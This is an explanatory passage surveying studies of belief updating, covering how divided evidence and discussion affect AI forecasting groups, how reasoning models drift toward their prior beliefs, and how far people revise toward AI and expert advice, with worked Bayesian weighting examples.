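Discussion is more useful when the agents have different evidence. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) compares forecasting groups by their Brier score, the average squared error of their probabilities. The score was 0.1647 when agents read different documents and then discussed them, 0.1698 when they read different documents without discussion, and 0.1815 when they all read the same documents and discussed them. Dividing up the evidence therefore improved the forecasts about three times as much as discussion did. Agents with divided evidence also read about 20% less text than agents in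 a standard debate with the same number of model calls.

### Predictable changes of mind

The prediction about changes of mind can be tested directly by checking whether an agent's current belief predicts how that belief will change next. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this in six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, disputed opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A separate model rated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning. The paper then measured the slope of the change in belief against the current belief, which should be zero for a Bayesian.

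When a single model reasoned step by step, it tended to become more convinced of whatever it already favoured. The slope of its change in belief against its starting belief was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. On disputed opinions, the slope averaged about 0.10, so a model that started a step at 80% would move five percentage points further upward than one that started at 30%. On forecasting questions, the average was only about 0.04, but models with steeper slopes made less accurate forecasts.

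Debate between two copies of a model gave mixed results. None of the 18 slopes for forecasting differed significantly from zero, but 11 of the 18 for academic papers did, all of them positive. The forecasting result is weak evidence of Bayesian behaviour because errors in rating the starting belief can hide a real positive slope. If the rating is too high by chance, the belief will seem to fall afterwards, which pushes the slope down.

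According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), modern reasoning models state probabilities that are generally consistent with one another within a dialogue, but they still don't update them accurately. Their beliefs moved far from the correct ones after only a few experiments. Relying on these beliefs lowered their success at the task by at least 30% compared with exact Bayesian updating.

People understand at least part of how new evidence should change another person's beliefs. Agranov and Detkova tested this in *Beliefs of Others* by asking participants to predict such changes. When the two people shared a prior, participants expected no shift on average, as Bayesian theory requires. When their priors differed, participants expected evidence to bring the other person closer to their own view. This is also correct for a Bayesian, who expects evidence to favour what they already believe.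 However, participants distinguished too little between strong and weak evidence.

### How far people move towards an AI system's estimate

In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and revised their forecast. On a scale where 1 means adopting the recommendation completely, they gave an average weight of 0.65 to a company's AI system, and 0.55 to both a personal AI system and a human expert. Rounds where the recommendation was far from the participant's first forecast counted more in these averages. Averaging over participants instead gives 0.41 for the personal AI system and 0.44 for the expert.

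Whether this is far enough depends on who is more accurate. If the errors in two forecasts are independent, the best weight for the other forecast is

(variance of your errors) / (variance of your errors + variance of the other's errors).

A weight of 0.55 on the adviser's forecast is right if the adviser's error variance is about 18% smaller than the participant's. If the adviser's errors are typically half as large, their variance is a quarter as large, and the weight should be 0.8. The adviser didn't revise its own forecast in these rounds, so the experiment tests only how the participant responds to the adviser, not how each responds to the other.

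Other experiments suggest that people revise their beliefs too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants watched an AI system succeed or fail and revised their estimates of its accuracy. Across 3,430 revisions, they moved in the right direction but only 52% as far as Bayes' rule required. Someone who should have raised an estimate from 60% to 70% would typically have stopped at about 65%. These estimates reflect how much people trust the system, which affects how far they move towards its answers.

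*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) likewise found that AI recommendations shifted people's beliefs, but that people still gave some weight to their own assessments even though the AI system was often more accurate. This can be reasonable, since a person may know something that the system doesn't. The paper also discusses an earlier study in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system's predictions and ignored how much those predictions relied on the same information as their own.

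These two mistakes can have opposite effects. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each start at 50% and raise the probability of pneumonia to 80% after looking at the same scan. If their evidence were independent, the combined probability would be 94%. If both had noticed the same shadow and nothing else, it would still be 80%. The radiologist can't tell which case applies from the two numbers alone, and also needs to know what the system based its prediction on.
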